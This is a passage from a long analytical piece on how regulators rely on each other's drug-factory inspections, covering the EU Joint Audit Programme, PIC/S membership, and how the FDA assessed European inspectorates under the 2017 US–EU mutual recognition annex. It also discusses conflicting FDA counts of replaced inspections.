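In October 2000, the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies decided to set up the JAP, the same year that PIC/S began reassessing its members. The programme covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under EU law, one member state's conclusion about a factory is valid in all the others. Other countries can't simply disregard a weak inspectorate's certificates, so a weak inspectorate is a problem for the whole area. PIC/S members face less risk from a weak member because they can ignore its reports.

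The European Medicines Agency's *Joint Audit Programme for EEA GMP inspectorates* (2020) calls for auditing each of the European Economic Area's 44 inspectorates every five years. An inspectorate can be audited sooner if its last audit produced many findings or if it has since reorganized. The inspectorate first assesses itself. Experienced inspectors from other countries then study its documents and usually visit, with at most two of them accompanying any one inspection. These auditors reach a conclusion on each indicator and agree on corrective actions with the inspectorate. A group of national representatives follows up on the actions until they are complete.

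MHRA's *Who inspects the Inspectors?* (2016) describes the programme from the other side. The British regulator had its turn in October 2015. It had spent six months preparing for the five-day audit, which included two observed inspections, according to a trade article also called *Who inspects the Inspectors?*

To keep to the five-year cycle, the programme needs nearly nine audits a year. It completed only three in 2022, when inspectorates were still recovering from the pandemic, and 11 in 2023, according to Heads of Medicines Agencies' *HMA/EMA Joint Audit Programme (JAP)*. It planned 15 for 2024. The European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) confirms nine in 2025. If all the audits planned for 2024 took place, the average over the four years would be 9.5, which is enough for a normal cycle but leaves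 little room to clear a backlog.

The European agencies and PIC/S have accepted each other's audits under an agreement in force since August 2016. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *Joint Audit Programme*, the common checklist made this possible. Countries that have a mutual recognition agreement with the EU can also send people to European audits as observers or full team members, but not as team leaders. If they disagree with the lead auditor, the report has to describe the disagreement. A partner country can therefore watch European inspectors at work and ask its own questions without organizing a separate audit.

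The programme has two weaknesses as evidence for outsiders. The agency may not share results outside the area unless the country concerned asks it to, so the public can't find out how often auditors judge an inspectorate deficient. The auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the colleagues they judge may audit them next, and the public can't check whether this makes them lenient. PIC/S has the same conflict, because its auditors also come from fellow members.

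The other weakness is that a bad audit result has no automatic consequence. If an inspectorate fails to correct a serious problem, the heads of the medicines agencies decide what to do. The 1998 US–EC annex was stricter with disputed authorities. The European approach gives an inspectorate time and help to improve, which is reasonable among countries that have to keep working together, but the other countries go on accepting its inspections in the meantime.

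### Whether membership produces trust

PIC/S says the scheme is based on mutual confidence, and its stated vision is a single inspection of each site that serves every regulator. Its guide explains how to judge a foreign factory from another authority's reports without a visit, but use of the guide is voluntary, according to Citeline's *New PIC/S Guide Offers Framework For Voluntary Reliance On Foreign GMP Inspections*. If membership leads to trust, we should see members accepting each other's reports even though they don't have to.

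Some regulators accept inspection reports from other PIC/S members. The heads of the Australian, British, Canadian, Singaporean and Swiss regulators issued a joint statement on accepting such reports, according to the trade article *Broader Acceptance of GMP Inspection Reports from PIC/S Countries*. In 2023 PIC/S and the EU also agreed on a pilot in which selected EU authorities and PIC/S members outside the EU would exchange reports.

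The trade article *PIC/S publishes Annual Report for 2022* describes a survey which found that some members did not trust the inspection reports of others, even though they had all passed the same audit or at least belonged to the same scheme. PIC/S then asked its members what prevented them from relying on each other's inspections, and 35 replied. The main barrier was national law. They also mentioned the difficulty of getting information, languages, the lack of a contact person, and differences in what inspections covered and how often they took place. Audits and joint visits can help reduce distrust, but they can't change a law that requires a regulator to do its own inspections.

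In a company survey with data for 2025, EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, found that foreign inspections had fallen, and called this a positive sign for reliance. However, inspections abroad by Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, whose regulators all belong to PIC/S, remained high. Some of those inspections will have been in countries outside the scheme, so the figures are only weak evidence that members distrust each other.

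The FDA is a harder test, because it had the resources to do its own inspections and had long been cautious about foreign inspectorates. It applied to join PIC/S in September 2005 and became a member in January 2011. Most EU inspectorates were already members, but shared membership was not enough for the FDA to start using their inspections in place of its own soon afterwards.

PIC/S membership was neither sufficient nor necessary for the FDA to recognize a foreign inspectorate's inspections. American law requires the FDA to determine for itself that the inspectorate is capable, and a PIC/S audit doesn't count as that determination. For the 2017 agreement with the EU, the FDA therefore assessed every member state separately, including countries that had belonged to PIC/S for decades. By July 2019 it had accepted all the EU inspectorates, including Bulgaria's, four years before Bulgaria joined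 PIC/S.

The FDA still benefited from joining. Its officials have since chaired PIC/S committees and helped to review Bulgaria's application, and the agency read other members' reports when it couldn't travel during the pandemic. It had also undergone the kind of examination it wanted to carry out on others, which probably made its requests easier for the Europeans to accept. When it assessed the EU inspectorates, it could send observers to audits the Europeans were already conducting, which used a checklist it knew from its own accession.

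## The 2017 US–EU agreement: how each inspectorate was assessed

In July 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to recognize foreign inspections, in the same act that let it share trade secrets with other regulators. The U.S. Code's *Recognition of foreign government inspections* allows the FDA to sign an agreement only with a government or agency that it has found capable of inspecting to American requirements. The FDA must first conduct whatever reviews and audits it thinks necessary to make that finding. It can then use the results of foreign inspections as evidence that a factory complies with GMP.

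The law doesn't specify how to judge capability, and the FDA had struggled with much the same question in the late 1990s. This time it began by observing the audits that European inspectorates carry out on each other under the JAP. The EU invited it to do so in September 2014, after the two sides had started comparing their inspections that May. In the first audit the FDA observed, British and Norwegian auditors examined Sweden's inspectorate (Brennan, 2017, *US and EU Forge Landmark Agreement to Mutually Recognize Drug Manufacturing Inspections*). By March 2017 the FDA had observed 13 more.

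The FDA also worked out in advance how it would decide whether an inspectorate was capable, as GAO had urged in 1999. Citeline's *US-EU Mutual Reliance On Drug Facility Inspections Nears Reality*, a trade article from before the agreement, describes a "decision model" the FDA was building for this purpose.

Dara Corrigan, the FDA official responsible for the new agreement, attributed the earlier failure to a lack of dedicated resources, gaps in what the two sides knew about each other's systems, and no clear path to implementation (IASLC Lung Cancer News, *Interview with Dara Corrigan, JD*, 2017). The FDA had a strong reason to try again. Since 2012, 41 percent of its foreign drug inspections had been in the EU, compared with 19 percent in India and 13 percent in China. Sometimes American and European inspectors visited the same plant in the same year, even if it had a strong record.

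The two governments had discussed the idea as part of a transatlantic trade deal that they never concluded. Michael Froman, the US Trade Representative, signed the new annex on 19 January 2017, and Cecilia Malmström, the EU's trade commissioner, signed it on 1 March. In the 1990s, consumer groups had worried about the influence of trade officials, but the FDA has more control under the new text than under the old one. Under the 1998 text, a joint committee was to vote authorities onto the list of those recognized. *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) lets each side decide which of the other's authorities to recognize, and the committee only keeps the list and discusses disagreements.

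### What "capable" and "equivalent" mean

The annex uses a different term for each side's decision. The FDA decides whether a European authority is "capable", and the EU decides whether the FDA is "equivalent".

The annex defines a capable authority as one that the FDA has found capable under the annex's criteria. This definition is circular, so the term's meaning depends on the criteria. Equivalence is defined more fully: the authority's regulatory system must be "sufficiently comparable" for its inspections and reports to give adequate information on whether a factory meets the requirements of the authorities concerned. The annex specifies that neither term requires identical procedures.

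This makes sense because a regulator that relies on a foreign inspection needs the information it produces, even if the procedure differs from its own. Suppose the FDA's investigators work through a factory system by system, while Irish inspectors follow a batch of tablets from the warehouse to the packaging line. Both should find out whether the factory investigated a failed batch properly. The difference in route doesn't matter to the FDA if the Irish report states what the inspectors examined and found. But if Irish inspectors tended to skip the laboratory, the FDA would be missing information it needs, even if the two agencies' manuals were identical.

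Requiring identical procedures would also have been impractical, because the FDA would have been asking 28 countries to replace their own procedures with a foreign agency's.

The two sides agreed on a single definition of GMP in 2017, whereas the 1998 annex had included separate American and European ones. The new definition describes GMP as systems that assure the proper design, monitoring and control of manufacturing, and it keeps the American wording about a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.

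### The criteria and the evidence

An authority on either side has to meet seven criteria, which Appendix 4 of the annex sets out:

1. It has legal authority to inspect factories against a GMP standard.
2. It manages conflicts of interest ethically.
3. It can evaluate risks and mitigate them.
4. It maintains appropriate oversight of the factories in its territory.
5. It has sufficient resources and uses them.
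6. Its inspectors have the training and skill to identify practices that may harm patients.
7. It has the tools to protect the public from poor-quality drugs.

These criteria are no more precise than the roughly 30 in the 1998 annex. They don't specify how many inspectors are enough or how often an authority should visit a factory, and Public Citizen could have made the same complaint about them. The evidence did improve, because each member state had to send the FDA a package of specified documents before the FDA would begin an assessment.

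| What the authority sent | What the FDA could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Report of a European audit that the FDA had three months' notice to observe | How the auditors judged the inspectorate and what it did about its weaknesses |
| Conflict-of-interest questionnaire, written by the FDA and signed by a head of the authority | Whether inspectors might have a stake in the companies they inspect |
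| Four inspection reports, including those from the inspections that auditors observed | What inspectors examine and how well they support their findings |
| Procedures for finalizing reports | How a draft becomes the official version |
| Training procedures, and the training files of the inspectors behind the four reports | Whether those inspectors were qualified for the work |
| Inventory of factories, by type | How much the authority has to oversee, and how difficult it is |

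The audit report came with supporting documents. The FDA had chosen the indicators it considered essential from the European audit checklist, and it asked for every document the auditors had cited for them. It also asked for every document cited for any indicator on which the auditors had required a correction. It could request further information or waive an item.

The package lets the FDA check a single inspection against several kinds of evidence. Suppose an FDA observer at a plant that makes injections sees an inspector accept a weak explanation for a contaminated vial. The FDA can check whether the inspector's report mentions the vial and whether the European auditors criticized her. Her training file shows whether she was trained in sterile manufacturing. The inventory shows how many other sterile plants the country has, which matters because a weakness in sterile inspections is much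 less serious in a country with one such plant than in a country with 40.

Four reports are a small sample, but the FDA's approach helps with the conflict of interest in the JAP, because the FDA sends its own observer and decides for itself after reading the auditors' report.

The annex fixed a timetable for each country. The EU had to send the final audit report at least 60 days before the package was due. The FDA then had 20 days to return a checklist of what it wanted, and the authority had 40 days to supply it. Once the FDA had an official English translation of everything, it had 70 days to decide.

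The FDA committed two assessment teams so that it could work on two countries at a time. Two teams would need 14 rounds of up to 70 days each, or as many as 980 days, to assess 28 countries. The schedule allowed 925 days, from 1 January 2017, when the first packages were due, to 15 July 2019, when the last assessments were due. The FDA therefore had to average less than its 70-day limit or work on more than two countries at once. In April 2017, Corrigan said that it was assessing five countries.

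The task was also larger than the number 28 suggests. The annex counts each country as one authority, but the German states and the Spanish regions have their own inspectorates.

### How the EU assessed the FDA

The EU had only one authority to assess, the FDA, and had to finish by 1 July 2017. It audited the FDA along the lines of the JAP and could take into account earlier audits, such as those by PIC/S. It also compared American GMP laws and regulations with its own, because equivalence concerns a whole regulatory system. In June 2017 it confirmed that the FDA could inspect at a level equivalent to the EU's, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

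So the FDA had far more assessing to do than the Europeans, as it would have had under the 1998 annex. But European auditors now did much of the fieldwork, and they would have visited these inspectorates anyway. The FDA had to observe, read and decide, whereas in 1999 it had planned to visit each country itself.

### Deadlines with consequences

Unlike the 1998 annex, the 2017 one attached a consequence to each of its main deadlines.

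The rules on accepting inspections were to apply from 1 November 2017 or once the FDA had completed eight assessments, whichever was later. If the FDA hadn't assessed all 28 countries by 15 July 2019, the annex would terminate. Both provisions depended on the member states sending complete packages on time, and each late package would extend the final deadline by 90 days. The EU could also end the annex if it formally objected to one of the FDA's assessments and the joint committee couldn't resolve the dispute.

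European importers had to wait longest for their main benefit. EU law requires a "qualified person" at the importing company to ensure that each batch of an imported medicine is tested again in Europe. The annex waives this for drugs made and tested in the United States, but the waiver could begin only once the FDA had recognized every member state's authority for human medicines. Importers and the countries already recognized therefore had a reason to want the slower countries to finish.

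The FDA met each interim target exactly. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Recognizes Eight EU Authorities, Triggers Mutual Recognition Provisions* lists the first eight authorities the FDA recognized, including that of the United Kingdom, which was still an EU member. EMA gives the dates for the others.

| Deadline | Total due | Countries the FDA recognized since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
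| 1 March 2018 | 12 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania |
| 1 June 2018 | 14 | Ireland, Lithuania |
| 1 December 2018 | 20 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Portugal |
| 15 July 2019 | 28 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |

Slovakia was the last, on 11 July 2019, four days before the annex would have terminated. The batch-testing waiver began the same day.

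The FDA passed every inspectorate it assessed and finished a few days before the deadline, which might suggest that it lowered its standards to save the agreement. The annex didn't strictly require it to pass any of them, because a negative assessment also counted as complete. But a rejection would have postponed the testing waiver, and the EU could have formally objected to it, so the FDA had a reason to be generous.

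There are also innocent explanations. The schedule set how many packages were due on each date without naming countries, so the Europeans could submit packages for their best-prepared inspectorates first and give the others another year or more. European auditors had also pointed out each inspectorate's weaknesses before its package arrived, and the package had to include the inspectorate's corrections.

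The FDA can also recognize an authority for only some products. According to the FDA's list of recognized authorities, *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Malta's recognition for human medicines excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. Slovakia's covers only chemically synthesized active ingredients for oral drugs, and only if the plant makes nothing else, so Slovak inspections can replace the FDA's at very few plants. The list gives no reasons for these limits, but they suggest that the FDA did not approve every authority automatically. They also mean that "all 28 recognized" overstates what the FDA accepted.

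The public can't settle the question, because the annex requires the two sides to publish the list of recognized authorities but not the assessments behind it. An authority that fails gets a detailed explanation, as it would have under the 1998 annex, but the public does not.

### The rules in practice

In early 2018 the FDA hadn't yet recognized the Irish inspectorate. If it wanted a routine inspection of an Irish plant that made tablets for both markets, it had to notify the Irish authority and EMA. They had 30 days to say whether a recognized inspectorate, such as Sweden's, would inspect the plant instead by the date the FDA had set. The FDA could join that inspection. If no recognized inspectorate would go, the FDA could inspect the plant itself, and the Irish authority could take part and receive the report.

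Since 1 June 2018 the FDA has been able to use Irish inspections directly. It asks the Irish authority for its latest report on the tablet plant, and the authority has 30 days to send it, half the usual time under the 1998 annex. The report contains trade secrets, which the FDA can now receive and send. The FDA has certified that every EU government can protect them, and in August 2017 it signed a confidentiality arrangement with EMA and the European Commission that covers full inspection reports.

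The FDA can use reports that a partner wrote before the FDA recognized it. The FDA calculates a "reference date" for each partner and uses reports of inspections that the partner completed on or after that date. The date depends on when PIC/S last reassessed the inspectorate, its protections against conflicts of interest, and when it finished correcting its weaknesses. Without this rule, the FDA would have had few usable reports in the first months after recognizing a country.

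Suppose the Irish inspectors found that the plant had released two batches of tablets before it finished investigating a damp storeroom. Under the 2017 annex, accepting the report means relying on its "factual findings", so the FDA accepts that the plant released the batches early and judges for itself how much this matters. This requires less trust than the 1998 annex, under which the FDA would normally have endorsed the report's conclusion too. The change probably made the agreement easier to carry out.

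The two sides also don't have to respond to the same facts in the same way. The FDA might send the plant a warning letter, a formal notice of violations that doesn't by itself stop sales. The Irish authority might issue a statement of non-compliance, which, according to the FDA, means the plant's products can no longer be sold in the EU.

If the FDA is still unsure about the storeroom after reading the report, it can ask the Irish authority to go back. The request must give a reason, the precise issues to examine and when the FDA wants the results. The authority then has 15 days to acknowledge the request and say whether it will inspect in time. If it already has documents that answer the question, it should say so and share them if the FDA asks. If it declines to inspect, the FDA can inspect the site itself, and the Irish authority can join.

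The annex also allows the FDA to refuse the report in "specific circumstances", such as material inconsistencies in the report, defective tablets on the market or other specific evidence of a serious concern. The FDA has to give its reasons to the Irish authority and the EU. It may also ask for clarification, which should normally include input from someone who was on the inspection.

Finally, the safeguard clause lets the FDA inspect the plant itself without waiting for anyone to decline. The FDA needs no evidence of a problem and only has to notify the EU in writing beforehand and let the Irish authority join. It therefore needs a better reason to reject an Irish report than to repeat an Irish inspection, which seems backwards if the aim is to avoid duplication. The only restraint is a sentence saying that such inspections should be an exception from normal practice. The FDA hasn't set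 a target for the share of inspections it will replace, so the best test of whether it follows that sentence is how many European plants it still inspects.

The same rules apply in the other direction. If a plant in New Jersey exports to Ireland, the Irish authority can ask the FDA for its report and has the same right to inspect for itself. EMA writes that member states "will not duplicate" FDA inspections, but only that "it is expected" that the FDA will not duplicate theirs.

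### Keeping and losing recognition

An inspectorate can deteriorate after it passes its assessment, for example if experienced staff retire or the government cuts its budget. The annex requires each side to monitor its own authorities through regular audits. The FDA requires every recognized European inspectorate to be audited every five to six years, and it may observe these audits. If an inspectorate goes six years without one, the FDA can audit it directly.

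This gives outsiders a remedy that the JAP lacks. If JAP audits are delayed long enough, an American agency has the right to come and look.

Either side can suspend its recognition of an authority. It must do so in "an objective and reasoned manner" and put its reasons in writing, but it doesn't need the other side's consent. If the FDA suspended the Irish inspectorate, it would no longer have to accept new Irish reports. It would still accept those written before the suspension unless it decided otherwise for health or safety reasons. The suspension would last until the two sides agreed to lift it or the inspectorate passed a reassessment, which would cover only the problems that led to it.

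That limit on reassessment is sensible. If the FDA's complaint is about how Irish inspectors handle sterile plants, there is little point in rechecking whether Irish law lets them enter factories.

### Products and inspections outside the agreement

The annex covers most marketed human medicines and their active ingredients, including biotechnology drugs, medical gases and homeopathic products. It excludes gene and cell therapies, as well as human blood, plasma, tissues and organs.

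Vaccines and medicines made from plasma have a provisional status. The two sides were to consider including them by 15 July 2022, after gaining experience from joint inspections. They postponed the decision because of the pandemic, and the FDA later planned to revisit it in July 2025. As of June 2026, they had set no new date but had agreed to begin technical cooperation on the matter, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. By contrast, the EU's agreements with Australia and Switzerland already cover vaccines.

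Most pre-approval inspections also remain separate. The annex allows one side to ask the other for such an inspection, and in 2022 Congress added the word "preapproval" to the law that authorises the FDA to rely on foreign inspections. But the FDA's findings of capability still cover only routine surveillance inspections. In 2023 the agency said it wanted to share inspections tied to particular drug applications, but only once it and its partners thoroughly understood each other's programmes. For now, it uses European surveillance reports to help decide whether it needs to make a pre-approval visit.

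Caution is reasonable here, because an audit of routine inspections provides little evidence of whether an inspectorate can check a factory against a drug application.

### FDA inspections in third countries

The annex requires each side to accept inspections that the other carries out in its own territory. For plants elsewhere, such as in India or China, each side can choose whether to accept the other's reports and on what conditions.

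The EU took eight years to start using this option. It first ran a pilot, and since 1 October 2025 national authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States (Taylor 2025, *Euro Roundup*). For example, if a company applies to sell a drug in Europe and its factory is in Hyderabad, the authority would normally need an inspection before deciding on the drug. If the FDA has inspected the factory recently, the company can include the FDA's report in its application, and the authority may decide, case by case, to postpone its own inspection.

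The European authority only postpones its inspection and can still carry it out later. EMA describes the arrangement as voluntary and risk-based, so two countries could reach different decisions about the same report.

Relying on each other's inspections in third countries could be worth more to the US and EU than the rest of the agreement, because both send inspectors a long way to the same plants. It also calls for more care, because an inspectorate that works well at home may do worse abroad, where its inspectors often announce their visits and depend on the company's interpreter. The EU has had a similar provision with Canada since April 2021.

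### Veterinary medicines

The original agreement left out veterinary medicines, which in many countries have a separate inspectorate. EU and US teams began auditing each other's veterinary systems in 2018, and in December 2019 the two sides agreed in principle to include these medicines, according to EMA's *Progress with EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections for veterinary medicines*.

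The FDA assessed inspectorates for veterinary medicines using the same process as for human drugs. On 30 May 2023 it recognized 16 member states, and the EU recognized the FDA. The FDA recognized nine more countries between June 2023 and September 2025. It finished the remaining assessments, for Croatia and Malta, on 29 May 2026, and the EU's batch-testing waiver for American veterinary medicines started that day.

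The FDA recognizes some inspectorates only for certain products. Its recognition of Bulgaria's inspectorate excludes sterile veterinary drugs, and its recognition of those in Cyprus, Romania and Slovakia also excludes biological products and highly potent drugs.

The veterinary assessments took three years from the first recognitions to the last, compared with 20 months for human medicines. The annex's termination clause applies only to human medicines, so the FDA could finish the veterinary assessments late without losing the agreement. The difference is weak evidence that the 2019 deadline sped up the human medicine assessments, since the FDA may have given animal drugs a lower priority.

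### Agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it also left the agreement. A separate UK–US agreement, which took effect on 1 January 2021, let the FDA keep using British inspections. The FDA had already assessed the British inspectorate in 2017. In June 2026, the two regulators announced that each would place a member of staff in the other's headquarters (FDA, 2026).

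The FDA signed an agreement with Switzerland on 12 January 2023, and it took effect on 27 July that year. Each side had to approve the other's inspectorate first. This is simpler than the staged start with the EU, and it works when each side has only one inspectorate. If the FDA and the EU had waited for all 28 countries, they would have had no benefit from the first 20 recognitions until the last country was ready.

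Both agreements cover human and animal drugs. They and the EU agreement are the only mutual recognition agreements on drug inspections that the FDA has in force. In May 2026 Mark Abdoo, the FDA's head of global policy, cited all three as examples of reliance, which he said was "not a retreat from sovereign decision-making" (Abdoo 2026, *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*).

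When the FDA withdrew its 1998 regulations in February 2026, one member of the public asked how an agreement could replace rules that Americans had been able to comment on. The FDA answered that the agreements bind the United States under international law, that Congress had authorized them in 2012, and that they had worked without new regulations. The FDA is probably right about the law, but the public has less say than it did in 1998.

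In a 2022 amendment, Congress required the FDA to periodically consider new partners for such agreements and report its conclusions every four years. The first report is due by 29 December 2026.

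## What the US–EU agreement has changed: the numbers

In the procedure GAO described in January 2022, the FDA uses its risk model to choose plants for routine inspection before looking for European reports. If a chosen plant is in a partner country, FDA staff request the local authority's latest report and check whether it covers the products that interest them. If it does, they classify the findings themselves and skip their own inspection, freeing the investigator to inspect another plant on the list.

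Each replaced inspection is therefore one the FDA had wanted to make, so the yearly count is a reasonable measure of the duplication avoided. However, the published counts sometimes differ.

### Replaced inspections by year

| Fiscal year | Partner inspections the FDA used | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 | GAO |
| 2019 | About 100 | GAO |
| 2020 | Over 160 | GAO |
| 2021 | Fewer than in 2020, plus about 30 outside Europe | GAO |
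| 2022 | 44, 129 or 144 | FDA quality reports, as others quote them |
| 2023 | 187, 190 or "almost 200" | FDA quality reports, GAO |
| 2024 | 198 or 206 | FDA quality report, FDA report to Congress |
| 2025 | 61, 69 or 392, depending on what counts | FDA quality report, FDA report to Congress |

Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, reported that in the agreement's first two years the FDA deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' findings. European authorities also made 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA made 14 at theirs. Those 29 inspections saved the FDA trips, but they didn't necessarily reduce the number of inspections a plant received, because European inspectors went instead. Abdoo gave no figure for American plants that European inspectors skipped, so these numbers mostly cover the FDA's savings.

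The FDA's quality reports seem to have given three different totals for the partner inspections it used in fiscal 2022. Redica, a data vendor, quotes 129 from the report on that year. FDA Law Blog's *OPQ’s State of Pharmaceutical Quality Report Is a Data Bonanza* (2024) cites 144 from the next year's report, and *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025) cites 44 from the one after that. Since 44 and 144 differ by a single digit, one of them may be a misprint. The FDA's use of partner inspections more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2023 if 44 is correct, but grew by about a third if 144 is.

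The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives 187 partner inspections for 2023, and Eglovitch quotes 190 from the following year's report, but the difference hardly matters. In 2024, partners accounted for 198 inspections, while the FDA made 540 surveillance and for-cause inspections abroad. Partners therefore supplied more than a quarter of the foreign inspections that the FDA could draw on that year.

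### The conflicting figures for fiscal 2025

The FDA has published three figures for fiscal 2025, which count different things:

- **61** partner inspections, which the FDA lists alongside its own surveillance and for-cause inspections of human drug plants.
- **69** partner inspections that the FDA used to evaluate plants named in drug applications, more than in any earlier year.
- **392** routine inspections by partners, plus one for-cause inspection. These come from the FDA's report to Congress, which also covers animal drugs and more kinds of human biological products.

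The figure of 69 is consistent with either of the others, since the FDA might use one European report both to replace a routine visit and to help decide on a new drug. But 61 and 392 both describe routine oversight and are hard to reconcile. The equivalent figures for fiscal 2024 were 198 in the quality report and 206 in the FDA's report to Congress, so the FDA's use of routine partner inspections either fell by more than two-thirds in 2025 or nearly doubled, depending on the report.

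The gap may come from a change of database. The FDA took the 2024 figures from an older tracking system and the 2025 figures from a newer one, and neither report says whether the switch changed what the FDA counted. The wider range of products doesn't explain the gap, because the report to Congress covered the same range in 2024, when the two figures differed by only eight. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether every inspection it counts replaced an FDA visit, but the wording was also the same in 2024.

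The FDA doesn't explain the fall to 61 either. It seems unlikely that the agency replaced the 137 lost partner inspections with its own, since it reported 275 inspections in the EU and the United Kingdom in 2024 and 278 in 2025. Those totals include device factories, though, so a drop in device inspections could hide a rise in drug inspections. Fewer European plants may instead have come up for inspection. The risk model considers the time since a plant's last inspection, and the FDA had just accepted nearly 400 partner inspections in two years.

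None of this settles the matter, and 2024 is the last year for which the FDA's figures roughly agree.

### The pandemic and inspections outside Europe

Before 2020 the FDA used European inspection reports only for plants in Europe. The agreement also allowed it to use reports on plants elsewhere, but the FDA hadn't yet assessed how well European inspectors worked in other countries. In March 2020, when it stopped most of its own inspections, it adopted an interim policy of accepting reports on plants outside Europe before it had finished those assessments.

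According to GAO, the FDA used reports of European inspections in countries such as India and China about 30 times in fiscal 2021. These reports were a real help because the FDA itself made only 34 inspections in India and China that year. By fiscal 2023, it used such reports fewer than five times. The FDA said it had fewer reports to use because European inspectors had been travelling less. The FDA's reports to Congress list 12 recognized inspections in India and China in 2024 and none in 2025.

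Even within Europe, the FDA replaced fewer of its own inspections with its partners' in 2021 and 2022 than in 2020, because its partners were also doing fewer inspections. Reliance works well when one regulator is short of staff, but much less well when the same event keeps every regulator's inspectors at home.

European reports from India and China are also of limited use to the FDA for lasting reasons. The FDA inspects more plants in those countries than other regulators do. Plants there are more likely than European ones to make drugs for the American and European markets in separate buildings or on separate lines, so a European inspector may spend a week at a plant in Hyderabad without entering the building that supplies the United States. The inspected company pays for the European visit, and its fee may not cover extra work for the FDA.

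During the pandemic, the FDA also used inspection reports from regulators with which it has no mutual recognition agreement. From fiscal 2021 to 2023, it used foreign inspection reports more than 120 times when reviewing drug applications. It used European reports more than 100 times and reports from other regulators fewer than 20 times. FDA officials told GAO that the other reports took a lot of work because staff had to judge each one separately. One was three pages long and had too little detail to use.

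This supports doing the slow assessments described earlier. They take a lot of work at the start, but without them the FDA has to decide for each report how far to trust the people who wrote it.

### Why the FDA still inspects European plants

The FDA counted 103 surveillance and for-cause inspections in Europe in fiscal 2025, including those by partners. If all 61 partner inspections took place there, the FDA made the other 42 itself. Officials gave GAO several reasons why it may still need to go:

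- The European inspection had a different scope. For example, inspectors may have examined a plant's tablets when the FDA wanted to know about its injections.
- Europe doesn't treat the product as a drug. Sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste are drugs in the United States but cosmetics in Europe, so there may be no drug inspection to rely on.
- The partner is too busy. The FDA can ask it to inspect a plant, but some requests go unmet by the time the FDA needs an answer.
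- The FDA wants its own evidence, for instance because a confidential informant has come forward or it expects to end up in court.

The rules can also differ. American rules require separate facilities for making penicillin, to keep traces of it out of other drugs. FDA officials say some other regulators don't require this, so a plant could hold a valid foreign certificate and still break American law.

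Most of these problems would remain even if every European inspection were excellent, so the FDA can't expect to stop visiting Europe altogether. But other regulators rely on each other more heavily. Those in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom told GAO that they use shared inspection results in most of their decisions about foreign manufacturers.

### Whether inspections moved to riskier plants

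The FDA's main argument for the agreement was that it would let the agency send investigators to plants that needed them more. FDA officials told GAO that a larger share of foreign trips now goes to India and China because the agency needs to visit Europe less. The yearly counts in GAO's two reports, which include pre-approval visits, partly support this.

| Fiscal year | FDA inspections abroad | In India and China | In Germany | In Canada |
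|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,035 | 380 (37%) | 72 | 56 |
| 2018 | 935 | 405 (43%) | 68 | 48 |
| 2019 | 977 | 472 (48%) | 69 | 70 |
| 2023 | 621 | 302 (49%) | 20 | 33 |

The effect is clearest in Germany, where the FDA made about 70 inspections a year until it recognized the German authorities in 2019, and only 20 in 2023. Part of that drop has other causes, since inspections also fell by half in Canada, which has no such agreement. But inspections in Germany fell by 71 percent, about twice the 36 percent decline in FDA inspections worldwide.

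The shift towards India and China is harder to credit to the agreement. Most of it came before 2019, when the FDA was replacing few inspections, and the two countries' share of inspections barely changed between 2019 and 2023. China was also difficult to enter for much of that period. The number of inspections in the two countries fell by more than a third because the FDA had fewer experienced investigators. Even with the replaced inspections added to the FDA's own, the total fell from about 1,770 in 2019 to about 1,265 in 2023, so in those years the agreement mainly offset part of a loss of capacity.

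By 2025, the FDA's inspections abroad appear to have shifted toward India and China, as the agreement's supporters predicted. The FDA's quality report lists 207 inspections in India and 163 in China that year. If partners carried out none of these, as the report to Congress indicates, the two countries received 68 percent of the FDA's surveillance and for-cause inspections abroad. The share is still 68 percent when the pre-approval inspections listed in the report to Congress are included. However, the reopening of China and growth in the number of Indian and Chinese plants would also have raised the share.

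Some plants in India or China are no riskier than some in Europe. In fiscal 2024, by Eglovitch's figures, about 2 percent of inspections in Europe received the most serious classification, compared with 13 percent in India and 7 percent in China. In 2025 the shares were 10.7 percent in Europe, 17.9 percent in India and 8 percent in China. The FDA makes more for-cause visits in the EU than in China, which probably explains part of why Europe did worse than China that year.

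The pandemic backlog also limited how far the FDA could follow its risk rankings. The agency treats an inspection as mandatory if it has never visited the plant or hasn't been there in five years, whatever the plant's risk score. These mandatory inspections made up 30 percent of planned surveillance inspections in fiscal 2020 and more than 80 percent in fiscal 2022. The FDA therefore probably used much of the time it saved in Europe to visit the plants that had waited longest. That may still be a good use of the time, since the FDA knows least about these plants.

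The shift could also lead more investigators to quit. FDA officials named travel as the biggest reason investigators leave, and described one who spent 41 hours in transit to China. Trips to Europe are easier, so by removing them the agreement makes the average trip harder. If more investigators leave as a result, the FDA loses some of the capacity it saved.

### When a second inspection is worth giving up

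Suppose an inspection misses a serious fault at a plant 20 percent of the time. Two independent inspections would both miss it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the FDA relies on an EU inspection instead of doing its own, the chance of missing the fault stays at 20 percent, but the FDA can inspect another plant.

Suppose the FDA has enough staff for 100 visits. It can repeat inspections at 100 European plants that its partners have just visited, or visit 100 plants elsewhere that nobody has inspected. In each group, ten plants have a serious fault.

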